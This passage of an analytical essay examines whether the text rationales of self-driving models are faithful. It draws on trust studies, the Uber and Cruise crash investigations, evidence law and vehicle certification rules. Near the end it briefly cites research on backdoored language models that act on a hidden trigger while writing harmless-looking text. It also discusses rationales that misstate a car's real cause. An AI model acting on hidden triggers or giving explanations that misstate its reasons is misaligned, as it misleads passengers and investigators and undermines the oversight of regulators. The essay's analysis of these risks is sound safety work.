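*ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) compared an assistant based on ChatGPT with a scripted one. Drivers' cognitive trust in the two was similar (4.82 and 4.64), but their affective, or emotional, trust was significantly higher for the ChatGPT assistant (3.77) than for the scripted one (2.63). A pleasant conversation can evidently make people feel closer to an assistant without changing their view of its competence. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* raises the possibility that an assistant's good advice could also make passengers more confident in the driving, because they deal with both through the same assistant.

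Other evaluations test only how convincing the text is. For *UniDrive* (2026), 25 licensed drivers chose between explanations written by different models. They preferred UniDrive's, which the paper presents as evidence that people find them more reliable and useful. AXIS, by Gyevnár, Lucas and Albrecht, has a better way of finding causes, because its language model uses a simulator to test what would happen if, for example, another vehicle were removed. But another language model, not passengers, judged the resulting explanations.

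### What a passenger can't notice

A passenger who hears "slowing for the pedestrian" can look for a pedestrian and feel whether the car slows, so they can catch an explanation that contradicts the scene or the motion, as Kaufman and colleagues' participants did. They will still miss some of these errors, such as when the explanation gives the wrong lane for a vehicle, particularly if they are reading or half asleep.

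In the earlier crosswalk scene, where only the braking van caused the car to slow, the explanation "slowing for the pedestrian" passes both checks. Even the most attentive passengers can't tell this car from one that yields to pedestrians. They would have to see what it does with a pedestrian present and no van braking, and on a real road that could mean watching it fail to stop.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a real car that show how easily a plausible reason can be wrong. The system, CW-Net, rates each possible trajectory for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". It then chooses a trajectory using only those ratings, which it also displays to the driver. The displayed concepts therefore help cause the choice, but the eight or ten ratings have to rank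 146 trajectories, so they probably carry more information than their labels suggest.

On a private track, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

The explanation "Stopping for the cone" would have matched the scene and the car's motion, but it would have been false. The faithful explanation mentioned a vehicle that didn't exist. Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that passengers would have rated the false explanation higher, so a developer who used such ratings to choose between the two would have picked the false one.

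In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the rating for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner received no information about cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. A separate emergency system had stopped the car. The driver was right to trust the car less, even though its driving looked faultless. This is one driver on a test track, but it is a rare example of an explanation improving the calibration of trust.

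Kenny and colleagues followed this with an online study of 100 people, who watched recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw information about the car's motion. When the car's behaviour was surprising, the first group was better at identifying what the planner had responded to (by 1.29 standard deviations), why it acted (1.00) and what it would do in a changed situation (0.61). The groups did not differ significantly when the behaviour was unsurprising.

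### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have tested how people respond to an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Kaufman and colleagues and Omeiza and colleagues used errors that participants could see. Kenny and colleagues compared faithful explanations with information about motion and measured understanding, not trust. The studies with language models did not establish what caused the car to drive as it did.

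A simulator experiment could fill this gap:

1. Program a car to slow for vehicles but not for pedestrians, so that the experimenters know the cause of every stop.
2. Have every participant ride through the same scenes, in which a van brakes ahead while a pedestrian waits at the kerb. One group hears "slowing for the van", another "slowing for the pedestrian", a third only "slowing down", and a fourth nothing. Ask how comfortable they are relying on the car.
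3. Show new scenes with only the van or only the pedestrian. Pause half of them before the car would react and ask whether it will slow. Let the others continue, and give participants a brake pedal.

A well-calibrated participant would brake when there is only a pedestrian and not when there is only a van. Each group's score would be the percentage who brake in the first kind of scene minus the percentage who brake in the second, regardless of how comfortable they felt. If 70% of the group with the faithful explanation braked in the pedestrian scenes and 20% in the van scenes, its score would be 50. If 30% and 20% of the group with the unfaithful explanation did so, its score would be 10.

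The experiment needs the groups that hear no reason, because people may assume that any car stops for pedestrians, even without an explanation. The false explanation does harm only if people who hear it do worse than those who hear no reason. The faithful explanation may not help much either, since "slowing for the van" doesn't reveal that the car would ignore the pedestrian. With about 45 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups if it were as large as the one Kenny and colleagues found for predicting the car's behaviour.

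Hardin proposes a related study in which some participants learn during the drive how closely the assistant is connected to the driving system. Researchers would measure trust and perceived risk before and after. The results would show how people react once they know about the gap, which participants in the experiment above would not be told about.

### Useful without being faithful

There is a reasonable case for explanations that don't report the cause of the car's action. A passenger who hears "slowing down" can put down a hot drink, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that such notice also raises trust if it comes early enough. But the notice is useful only if the car then slows, and a model can contradict its stated decision within seconds, as Commit2Drive often did.

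Reassurance can also be valuable in itself. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. A nervous passenger in a driverless taxi can't take the wheel, so a calming but inaccurate explanation may seem harmless.

The main objection is that such explanations encourage people to rely on the model where it is weakest. A language model can write an equally confident sentence whether or not the planner is working well, and the sentence will sound best when it describes what a competent driver would have noticed. In the cyclist test, a commentary system could have produced "stopping for the cyclist" every time. The driver would then have had no reason to slow down, and only the emergency system could have prevented a collision. People also have the most reason to rely on the text when they can't judge the scene themselves,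 such as in fog or at a confusing junction, where the model may also perform poorly.

This objection is strongest for drivers who have to supervise the car. It is weaker for taxi passengers, but a false explanation can still mislead them when they decide whether to get in, press the stop button or send their children in the same car.

One compromise is to announce the maneuver and leave out the reason unless tests have shown the reason is faithful. That would probably suit passengers but may not suit drivers who share control. In Koo and colleagues' experiment, the drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran off the edge of the road most often. The researchers suspect the message encouraged these drivers to leave the driving to the car, even though it was only braking and they still had to steer.

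## Crash investigation: what a logged rationale could and could not prove

Unlike passengers, crash investigators can examine a car's records and rerun its software. Two pedestrian crashes, involving an Uber test vehicle in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, show how much investigators can establish from such records even though neither car generated rationales. Both cars had separate software for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path, and each part left its own records.

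### Tempe, 2018: slowing for a different reason

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, relied heavily on the driving system's log. For each moment, the log contained the type of object the software had taken her for, the path it expected her to follow and the action it planned:

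| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classified as | Predicted position or path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Outside the car's path | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around it |
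| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

To explain these entries, investigators also needed details of how the software worked that would hardly have fit in a ten-word sentence. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In an emergency, it also delayed hard braking for a second because Uber was worried about false alarms.

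The car was already slowing before the software predicted a collision because, 3.6 seconds before impact, it had planned to slow for a right turn at the next junction. Suppose it had produced the rationale "slowing for the cyclist" 1.2 seconds before impact. This would have matched the car's motion and roughly matched the scene, but it would have given the wrong cause. It would also have suggested that the car was responding to Herzberg while the software was holding back the brakes. The rationale "slowing for the right turn" would have been faithful, but it would not have mentioned her.

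The NTSB could check parts of Uber's log against other records. Volvo's control modules had separately recorded the car's movements, and the two sets of data matched. Phone records and video from inside the car showed that the safety operator had been streaming a television programme. Investigators can't check a rationale this way, because no second instrument records a model's reasons.

### San Francisco, 2023: a false statement that would have helped

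On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. The outside review that Cruise (2024) published includes a technical annex by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent examined the car's detections, predictions and plans frame by frame, and interviewed Cruise employees.

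The software last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact because something unidentified was in the road. By then, the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly located her at the side of the car. It therefore treated the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and began moving again 0.05 seconds later.

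The rationale "pulling over after a side collision" would have been ungrounded but faithful. Because it was faithful, it would have led engineers to the error that set the car moving, and Cruise needed that kind of help. According to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. The rationale would not, however, have revealed the map error, which Exponent considered a contributing factor.

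"Braking for an unknown object" would also have been accurate, but it could have misled investigators into thinking that the car then drove on because the software no longer recognised her as a person. The car drove on because the software had her position wrong. Exponent found that the classification made no difference, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian.

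Even a timeline in hundredths of a second did not settle whether the taxi should have done better. Exponent concluded that the taxi might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the other car hit her. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have avoided contact. Koopman emphasises that calculation and adds that the taxi had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane a few seconds earlier. The public can't check all of Exponent's work because the published analysis is heavily redacted, as Stanford CIS (2024) noted. Stanford CIS also noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

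The Cruise case also shows the danger of letting a company choose which records to release. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended just before its car hit the pedestrian. A model that plans ten times a second could write 300 rationales in the 30 seconds before a crash, and a company could mislead people just as easily by quoting only one of them.

### When the software doesn't classify objects separately

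In Uber's system, the label "bicycle" affected the path the software predicted for Herzberg, and the car planned around that prediction. The log therefore recorded something the planner used.

An end-to-end driving network, which goes from camera images to a trajectory without separate stages, may have no object labels like those in Uber's log. If it also writes rationales, they may be the only readable description of the scene it produces. But the editing experiments showed that a model's trajectory may hardly respond to the words in its rationale. Investigators would have to establish that the trajectory responded to the word "pedestrian" before treating that word like an entry in Uber's log.

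In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after reports that cars had run red lights and entered lanes for oncoming traffic. Tesla describes recent versions of this software as end-to-end. NHTSA based its decision to investigate on owners' complaints, media reports and crash reports from Tesla, which can reveal a pattern of dangerous driving without explaining why the network drove that way.

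### What the law requires companies to record

Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data such as speed and braking when the car crashes. US federal rules do not require recorders, but they specify what any recorder must save. The long-standing minimum for data such as speed is five seconds before the crash, sampled twice a second. In December 2024, NHTSA issued a rule raising this to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second. The European Union requires event data recorders in new cars.

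These recorders can show that a car failed to slow, but not what its software detected. In Tempe, Volvo's modules recorded the vehicle's motion, but the module for the factory-fitted safety systems recorded nothing about their operation because Uber's software had switched them off.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a separate record of events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, and starting an emergency maneuver. For some events, the car must also store a reason from a fixed list, such as that the driver braked. These reasons are the closest these rules come to requiring a rationale, but they mostly explain why control passed between the car and the driver, not why the car slowed down. The regulation also requires companies to be able to identify the software version in use, which investigators would need for a replay.

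California law requires autonomous vehicles to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years.

Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems, though it loosened these requirements in June 2025. Each report includes an account of the crash that the company writes afterwards. Cruise's first reports on the San Francisco crash didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

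None of these rules specifically requires companies to save text that a driving model generates, the model's weights or its internal computations.

### "Slowing for the pedestrian", from a car that did not slow

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk at 8 metres per second and hits a pedestrian without slowing. Its log from one second before impact contains the rationale "slowing for the pedestrian". The victim's lawyer may present the sentence as proof that the car detected the pedestrian, while the software company may present it as proof that the brakes failed. There are at least six possible explanations:

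| Possible explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The sentence belongs to a different moment | Its timestamp doesn't match the plan the car was following |
| The model planned to slow, but the car didn't carry out the plan | The stored trajectory slows, but the wheel speeds don't |
| The model planned to slow too late or too little | The stored trajectory slows slightly but still reaches the pedestrian |
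| The text reported the pedestrian, but the trajectory didn't respond | The text changes when the pedestrian is missing from the images, but the trajectory doesn't |
| The model writes "pedestrian" at any crosswalk | The text stays the same when the pedestrian is missing |
| The model usually slows here, but its random choices led to a bad plan | Most reruns with different random choices slow down |

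More than one may be true. For example, a model might write "pedestrian" at any crosswalk and also ignore its own text.

Investigators can test the first three with stored records alone. If the planned positions after one, two, three and four seconds are 7, 12, 15 and 16 metres, the planned trajectory slowed the car, and the fault probably lies in the brakes or the software that controls them. If the positions are 8, 16, 24 and 32 metres, the planned trajectory kept the car at a constant speed, contrary to the logged rationale.

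To test the other explanations, investigators would have to replay the moment:

1. **Repeat it exactly.** Run the same model with the same inputs and the same random seed, the number that determines its random choices. The text and trajectory should match the log almost exactly. If they don't, the remaining tests may not apply to what happened in the car.
2. **Change only the seed.** Run the model 100 times. If 95 of the plans slow down, the plan before the crash was a rare failure. If only 5 do, the model regularly fails in this scene.
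3. **Change only the text.** Return to the original seed and try different text, with a paraphrase as a control. If "stop for the pedestrian" makes the car brake, the text could affect the plan, but the original wording didn't have enough effect.
4. **Remove the pedestrian.** Erase the pedestrian from every frame and see whether the text and the trajectory change.
5. **Change the recorded motion.** Give the model a motion history in which the car was already slowing. If it now brakes, its earlier steady speed may have outweighed the pedestrian. This test matters because past motion strongly affects the plans of models such as Alpamayo 1.5.

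For the text edits, investigators should reuse the decoder's original random starting values rather than regenerate them from the seed, which may produce different values once the text has changed.

Suppose the exact replay matches the log, and 92 of the 100 runs with different seeds keep their speed. Suppose also that changing the text moves the trajectory's position at four seconds by less than half a metre, and that removing the pedestrian changes the text to "keep lane" but leaves the trajectory the same. The model then probably detected the pedestrian and mentioned it in the text, but didn't use it in planning. The rationale would be good evidence that the model detected the pedestrian, but no evidence that it responded. Engineers would need to fix the planning, since better cameras would not have helped.

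If the rationale had still mentioned a pedestrian after the pedestrian was erased from the images, it would not have been good evidence that the model had even detected the pedestrian. Investigators would first need to check that no shadow or reflection remained in the images and that the model hadn't responded to someone else nearby.

### From one plan to the whole crash

Replaying one plan doesn't show whether the car could have avoided the crash. The car replans so often that investigators would have to replay at least the last few seconds. If a changed plan makes the car brake, the images recorded after that no longer match where the car would have been, so investigators need a simulator for the rest of the replay.

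Volvo ran such a simulation after the Tempe crash to test its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off. Because Herzberg's exact movements were uncertain, Volvo simulated 20 versions of them. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the simulation, the sensors worked perfectly, so the results were probably better than they would have been on the road.

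Companies also make claims about what new software would have done in a past crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. When Cruise recalled its software, it told NHTSA that the updated version would have stayed still after hitting the pedestrian. These claims may be right, but they concern the new software and come from the company responsible for the old one. Outside investigators need to be able to run the original version themselves.

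### What companies would have to keep

Other researchers can reproduce the outputs that Yu and colleagues studied because NVIDIA has released both the model and the simulator. A carmaker may never release its weights, and a software update may overwrite the version in the car. For an investigator to replay a crash, the company would have to keep:

- the camera frames exactly as the model received them, along with the car's motion history, route instructions and any text prompt
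- the model's weights, code and settings, and details of the processor that ran it
- the random seed, the words the model generated and the decoder's random starting values
- every rationale and trajectory with its timestamp, including a note of when the model wrote no rationale
- the commands sent to the brakes and steering, and any action by a separate safety system

The processor matters because small differences in rounding can change a model's output. Ordinary dashcam footage may not be enough to reproduce that output, because its resolution may differ from that of the model's original input, and compression changes the images.

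The text would take up the least space. Ten sentences a second, at 60 characters each, add up to about 18 kilobytes in half a minute. Four cameras recording uncompressed full-HD images ten times a second would produce about 7.5 gigabytes in the same time. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but the company would need only one copy of each version for all its cars.

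A company that wanted to save storage might keep the text and delete the images, which would leave investigators with an explanation they couldn't test. If a company can't keep everything, it should at least save the complete record whenever the car detects a collision or brakes hard. This would still miss some cases, because a car may fail to detect a collision or, as Cruise's did, misjudge what kind it was.

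### Rationales in court

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert evidence to rest on reliable methods, including when the expert relies on AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents law professor Jeffrey Bellin's view that current rules mostly work but leave a gap when non-experts testify about what an AI system produced. That gap might include a police officer's testimony that a car's screen read "slowing for the pedestrian."

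A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability standards to AI evidence offered without an expert. The advisory committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee above it sent the draft back for further study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes plans for an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project.

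The draft is still a useful guide to what a judge might ask. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the accompanying note, courts should consider what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A company that had kept only the text of the rationale would have trouble answering these questions.

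How much a logged rationale's reliability matters depends on what it is used to prove. To decide whether a passenger received a warning, a court needs to know only that the car displayed the rationale. But if a lawyer uses it to prove why the car braked, the court mainly has to decide whether it is true.

The draft note says courts should usually reject a system's result as evidence when nobody can explain how the system reached it, but allows an expert to rely on studies showing a low error rate. For a rationale, the relevant error rate is how often the stated cause was not the real one. The rates at which rationales match the scene or the trajectory don't measure this, though a company might cite them instead. The published experiments on driving models don't provide the error rate a court would need.

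## Certification: whether a rationale can support the approval of a driving system

Courts consider a car's explanation after something has gone wrong, but regulators have to judge in advance whether a driving system is safe enough. A company might offer them thousands of logged rationales as evidence that its cars react to the right things. Approval rules focus on how a car drives and how its maker manages risk, but they give companies a lot of freedom in choosing evidence.

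### How regulators approve a car that drives itself

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two main legal systems. EU countries use type approval, in which an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards.

A conventional standard can define a brake test by speed and stopping distance. Automated driving involves too many situations for such tests alone, so regulators combine several kinds of evidence. They audit the company's procedures for finding and dealing with hazards (its safety management system). They test the car in selected scenarios on a track, on roads or in simulation. They review a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

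Proving that a driving system is safe through road testing alone would take too long. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this target, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A thousand cars running day and night would take nearly three and a half years, and a major software update could make the result obsolete.

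A safety case has to argue that the car will handle untested situations as well as it handled the tested ones. The company would find this much easier to argue if it knew why the car acts as it does, so rationales are tempting as evidence.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different vehicle treaties. The vote took place on 24 June, and one of the texts is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). That regulation takes effect in a country only through that country's own law, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy it into federal rules.

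The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, provides for type approval and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object.

In March, Japan's representative told the forum that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The January draft of the global regulation set no numerical performance limits and required no particular technology, according to Sidley's analysis. It did require manufacturers to help authorities interpret the data that a car records. This is the closest requirement to an explanation that Sidley describes, but guidance on reading the data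 doesn't explain why a car braked.

Guidance on what evidence companies should provide is still in preparation, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

A separate UN group is working on AI in vehicles. Britain and Germany proposed it in 2025, arguing that approval authorities lacked a "frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop AI, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. The group's May 2026 draft covers end-to-end driving systems and lists "blackbox behaviour" as a risk, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also lists insufficient documentation, which a later version words as "insufficient documentation and traceability", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*. Both versions group this risk with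 poor governance, so "traceability" probably means records of how a company built the system, not of why a car braked. The group plans to submit a formal document in June 2027.

### European and British law

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. At any speed up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

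The regulation also sets a minimum for people who suddenly enter the car's lane. The car must avoid a collision if the time it would take to reach them is longer than

*v* / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here *v* is the car's speed relative to the person, β is its maximum braking (6 metres per second squared for most vehicles), ρ is a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes need to reach full force. At 8 metres per second, the limit is 0.67 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.92 seconds, or about 7.3 metres. The requirement applies only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

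A car can meet all these limits without giving any reason for its actions. Reasons appear in the regulation's performance requirements mainly in connection with data recording. The car must store a "Reason for the occurrence, as appropriate" for events such as the start of an emergency maneuver or an abandoned lane change, but slowing normally for a pedestrian is not one of these events.

Rationales could still become part of an EU approval through the company's documents. The authority must use spot checks and tests to verify that the company has built the design it describes. If the company stated that the rationale controls the car's path, the authority could edit the rationale and see whether the path changed. A company that made this claim about a model like ORION would fail this check.

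The EU's AI Act adds little for now. It treats vehicles as products with their own safety laws, so most of its duties for high-risk AI don't apply to them directly, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes approval rules for driving systems. Those requirements include keeping logs and making a system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output, so future vehicle rules may require more than current ones. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not driving.

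Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a test of whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, which a vehicle could pass without being able to explain its decisions. The government's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Two voluntary standards give companies more help with the safety argument. UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case should cover but lets the company choose its technology and performance thresholds. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, including how to argue that an AI system is safe. A company could offer rationales as evidence under either standard, but it would have to justify relying on them.

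### "The vehicle yields to pedestrians for the right reason"

Suppose a company makes this claim in its safety case. It is a sensible thing to want to show, because a car that slows only when the van ahead brakes would do well on busy streets and badly on empty ones. If the company's evidence is a log of rationales such as "slowing for the pedestrian", it needs at least four supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Existing test | What the test leaves open |
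|---|---|---|
| Grounded: the pedestrian is really there and visible | Compare the text with the camera images | Whether the pedestrian affected the car |
| Consistent: the plan slows, and so does the car | Compare the text with the planned path and the car's later movement | Whether the text and the path merely had a common cause |
| Faithful: the pedestrian caused the slowing | Erase the pedestrian and run the model again | Whether the pedestrian also matters in other scenes |
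| Stable: the first three claims hold outside the test set | Repeat the tests in new places, weather and light, and after each software update | Conditions that nobody thought to test |

No regulator or standards body has set an accepted threshold for any of the four. NVIDIA's consistency score of 0.85, for example, measured progress in training, and nobody has established whether it is high enough for a car on the road.

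There are also few published results for this maneuver. In Yu and colleagues' set of 150 rationales from Alpamayo 1.5, only three of the eight about yielding were reliable. With so few examples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Manalu and colleagues erased objects, which is the right kind of test for the third claim, but they did not report how often the planned path changed in response.

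High scores on each claim would not be enough if the errors fell in different cases. If the first three claims each held in 95% of cases, all three might hold together in only 85%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of rationales name the wrong cause, a company would need to test 299 randomly chosen cases and find no errors. That result would apply only to the software version tested and the kind of driving sampled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises UN advice that an update should not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. A company relying on rationales should apply the same rule to them, since an update could make the text less faithful without changing the driving.

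The log also leaves out the most dangerous cases. It shows what happened when the model mentioned a pedestrian, but when the model fails to detect one, its explanation may be only "keep lane". Even if every explanation of why the car yielded were faithful, they would not show that it yields often enough.

A rationale would add evidence to a safety case only in scenes that nobody had rerun. If engineers erase the pedestrian from a scene, rerun it, and see that the car no longer slows, they know that the pedestrian mattered in that scene and don't need the rationale. The value of rationales in a safety case therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth claim, for which the evidence is weakest.

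EU rules allow a company to use simulated driving as evidence, but they require an assessment of whether the simulation is credible. Rationales should be assessed in the same way. Before giving them any weight, an authority could require the company to report how often they were wrong about the cause in cases it did not choose.

### The rationale as a specification

Yu and colleagues propose a use for the rationale that depends less on its faithfulness. They treat it as a candidate specification of what the car should do and check whether the planned path matches. If the rationale describes yielding but the car would keep its speed on the planned path, something is wrong, whether or not the rationale normally affects the path.

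A company could make a measurable claim about a check that compares a model's explanation with its planned path, such as what share of unsafe plans the check catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Yu and colleagues cite research on deliberately corrupted language models, which acted on a hidden trigger while writing harmless-looking text. A consistency check might catch a driving model that did this, but only if the harmful path contradicted the text.

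This check is weak because the model writes its own specification. Engineers normally write a specification separately from the system they test, so that a mistake in one is less likely to appear in the other. A model that overlooks a pedestrian can write "keep speed", plan a path that does so, and still pass the check.

The rationales were also least reliable where a good specification would be most useful. Besides the three of eight for yielding, only six of 13 rationales about finding a gap in traffic and three of ten about accelerating to overtake were reliable. Yu and colleagues conclude that the weaker categories need more screening before anyone uses them this way. In a safety case, the check could reasonably count as an extra layer of protection with measured error rates, but not as proof that the car understands the scene.

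### The rationale as an aid to developers

A more modest position is that engineers should use rationales to find faults, but not as evidence that the faults are gone. Engineers can search text quickly, whereas erasing objects and rerunning the model takes time.

Rationales can help engineers find faults even if many of the rationales are unfaithful. Suppose a fleet logs 100,000 occasions on which a car slowed at a crosswalk while someone was crossing, and in 400 of them the rationale mentions only the vehicle ahead. Engineers could erase that vehicle from the 400 recordings, rerun the driving model on them, and check whether the car still slows. If it doesn't, they have found a dangerous fault. The safety case would then cite the reruns and the repair, not the rationales.

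This use needs no accepted threshold, because the engineers test each suspicion before acting on it. But finding no problems is weak evidence that there are none. A model that writes "pedestrian" at every crosswalk would never appear among the 400, even if it was reacting only to vehicles.

### Explanations taken from test scenarios

An explanation doesn't have to come from the driving model. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, derive explanations from the scenarios that engineers write to specify and test a system. Each scenario has three parts, which for a car might be:

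- Given that the car is approaching a crosswalk
- When a pedestrian starts to cross
- Then the car yields

If someone asks why the car yielded, a program finds the matching scenario and rewrites it as "because a pedestrian started to cross at the crosswalk". The EU regulation already contains a list that would suit this method, which pairs a pedestrian crossing with "Yield, decelerate, stop" and a slowing vehicle ahead with "Follow vehicle, decelerate, stop".

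These explanations would be easier to audit than a model's own text, because engineers can review the wording in advance and an authority can repeat the test behind each explanation. Dominik and Drechsler present the method mainly as a development aid, though they also expect it to help users and other machines.

They demonstrated it on a processor, however, and a neural network is a harder case. Engineers may write ordinary code to carry out a scenario, but a driving network learns from recorded driving and may pass the scenario's test for some other reason. The explanation would then describe what the car was supposed to react to, because it restates the specification and is only as trustworthy as the tests behind it. In the crosswalk scene with both a pedestrian and a braking van, both of the EU's entries match, and nothing in the method shows which one the network responded to.

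### Giving the text no weight

The remaining position is to ignore what the model writes and judge the car by its behaviour and by independent checks. This is closest to how the EU's pedestrian requirements work. It doesn't mean giving up on reasons, because well-chosen scenarios can separate a right reason from a wrong one without any text. The table shows how three cars would behave if each reacted to something different:

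| Scene | Reacts to pedestrians and vehicles | Reacts only to vehicles | Reacts to vehicles and crosswalk markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk, van braking ahead | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk, no van | Slows | Keeps speed | Slows |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere, no van | Slows | Keeps speed | Keeps speed |
| Empty crosswalk, no van | Keeps speed | Keeps speed | Slows |

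All three cars could produce the explanation "slowing for the pedestrian" in the first scene, but the other scenes distinguish them. The EU regulation lists crossings on and off a crosswalk as separate events to consider.

An overall pass rate would hide these differences. Some robotics researchers make this argument about vision-language-action models in general. A robot may succeed at a task because it has learned how to act in the physical world or because the test resembles its training data, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. They therefore think current evaluations can't show that a model's grasp of language and images carries over to physical action. Cercola and colleagues found such a gap in Alpamayo 1.5, which represented a stationary obstacle almost perfectly but still braked too late.

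Some verification of physical reasoning in these models is still possible, although that argument is sometimes taken to rule it out. The researchers recommend tests that vary one factor at a time, which don't require access to the inside of the model. For a car, testers could keep the pedestrian the same and vary the distance, the speed or the wetness of the road.

Independent checks can also protect people when the model fails. Yu and colleagues describe monitors that compare a planned path with the predicted movements of other road users and hand control to a backup system if the two conflict. Other checks enforce mathematically defined safe distances. None of these checks uses the rationale, so an invented one can't affect them.

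However, behavioural tests can rule out only the wrong reasons that someone thought to test for. For example, a car might respond to something peculiar to the dummies on a test track, and the four scenes in the table would not reveal it. Developers could find other wrong reasons to test for in logged rationales, which is another reason to keep them.

A car can also behave safely while lacking a layer of protection. In Kenny and colleagues' track test, the planner ignored a cyclist, and only a separate emergency system stopped the car. An authority that watched only the car's behaviour would have passed it, although one fault in the emergency system could have led to a collision. Testing the planner with the emergency system switched off, in simulation or with a dummy cyclist, would have exposed the problem without anyone reading an explanation.
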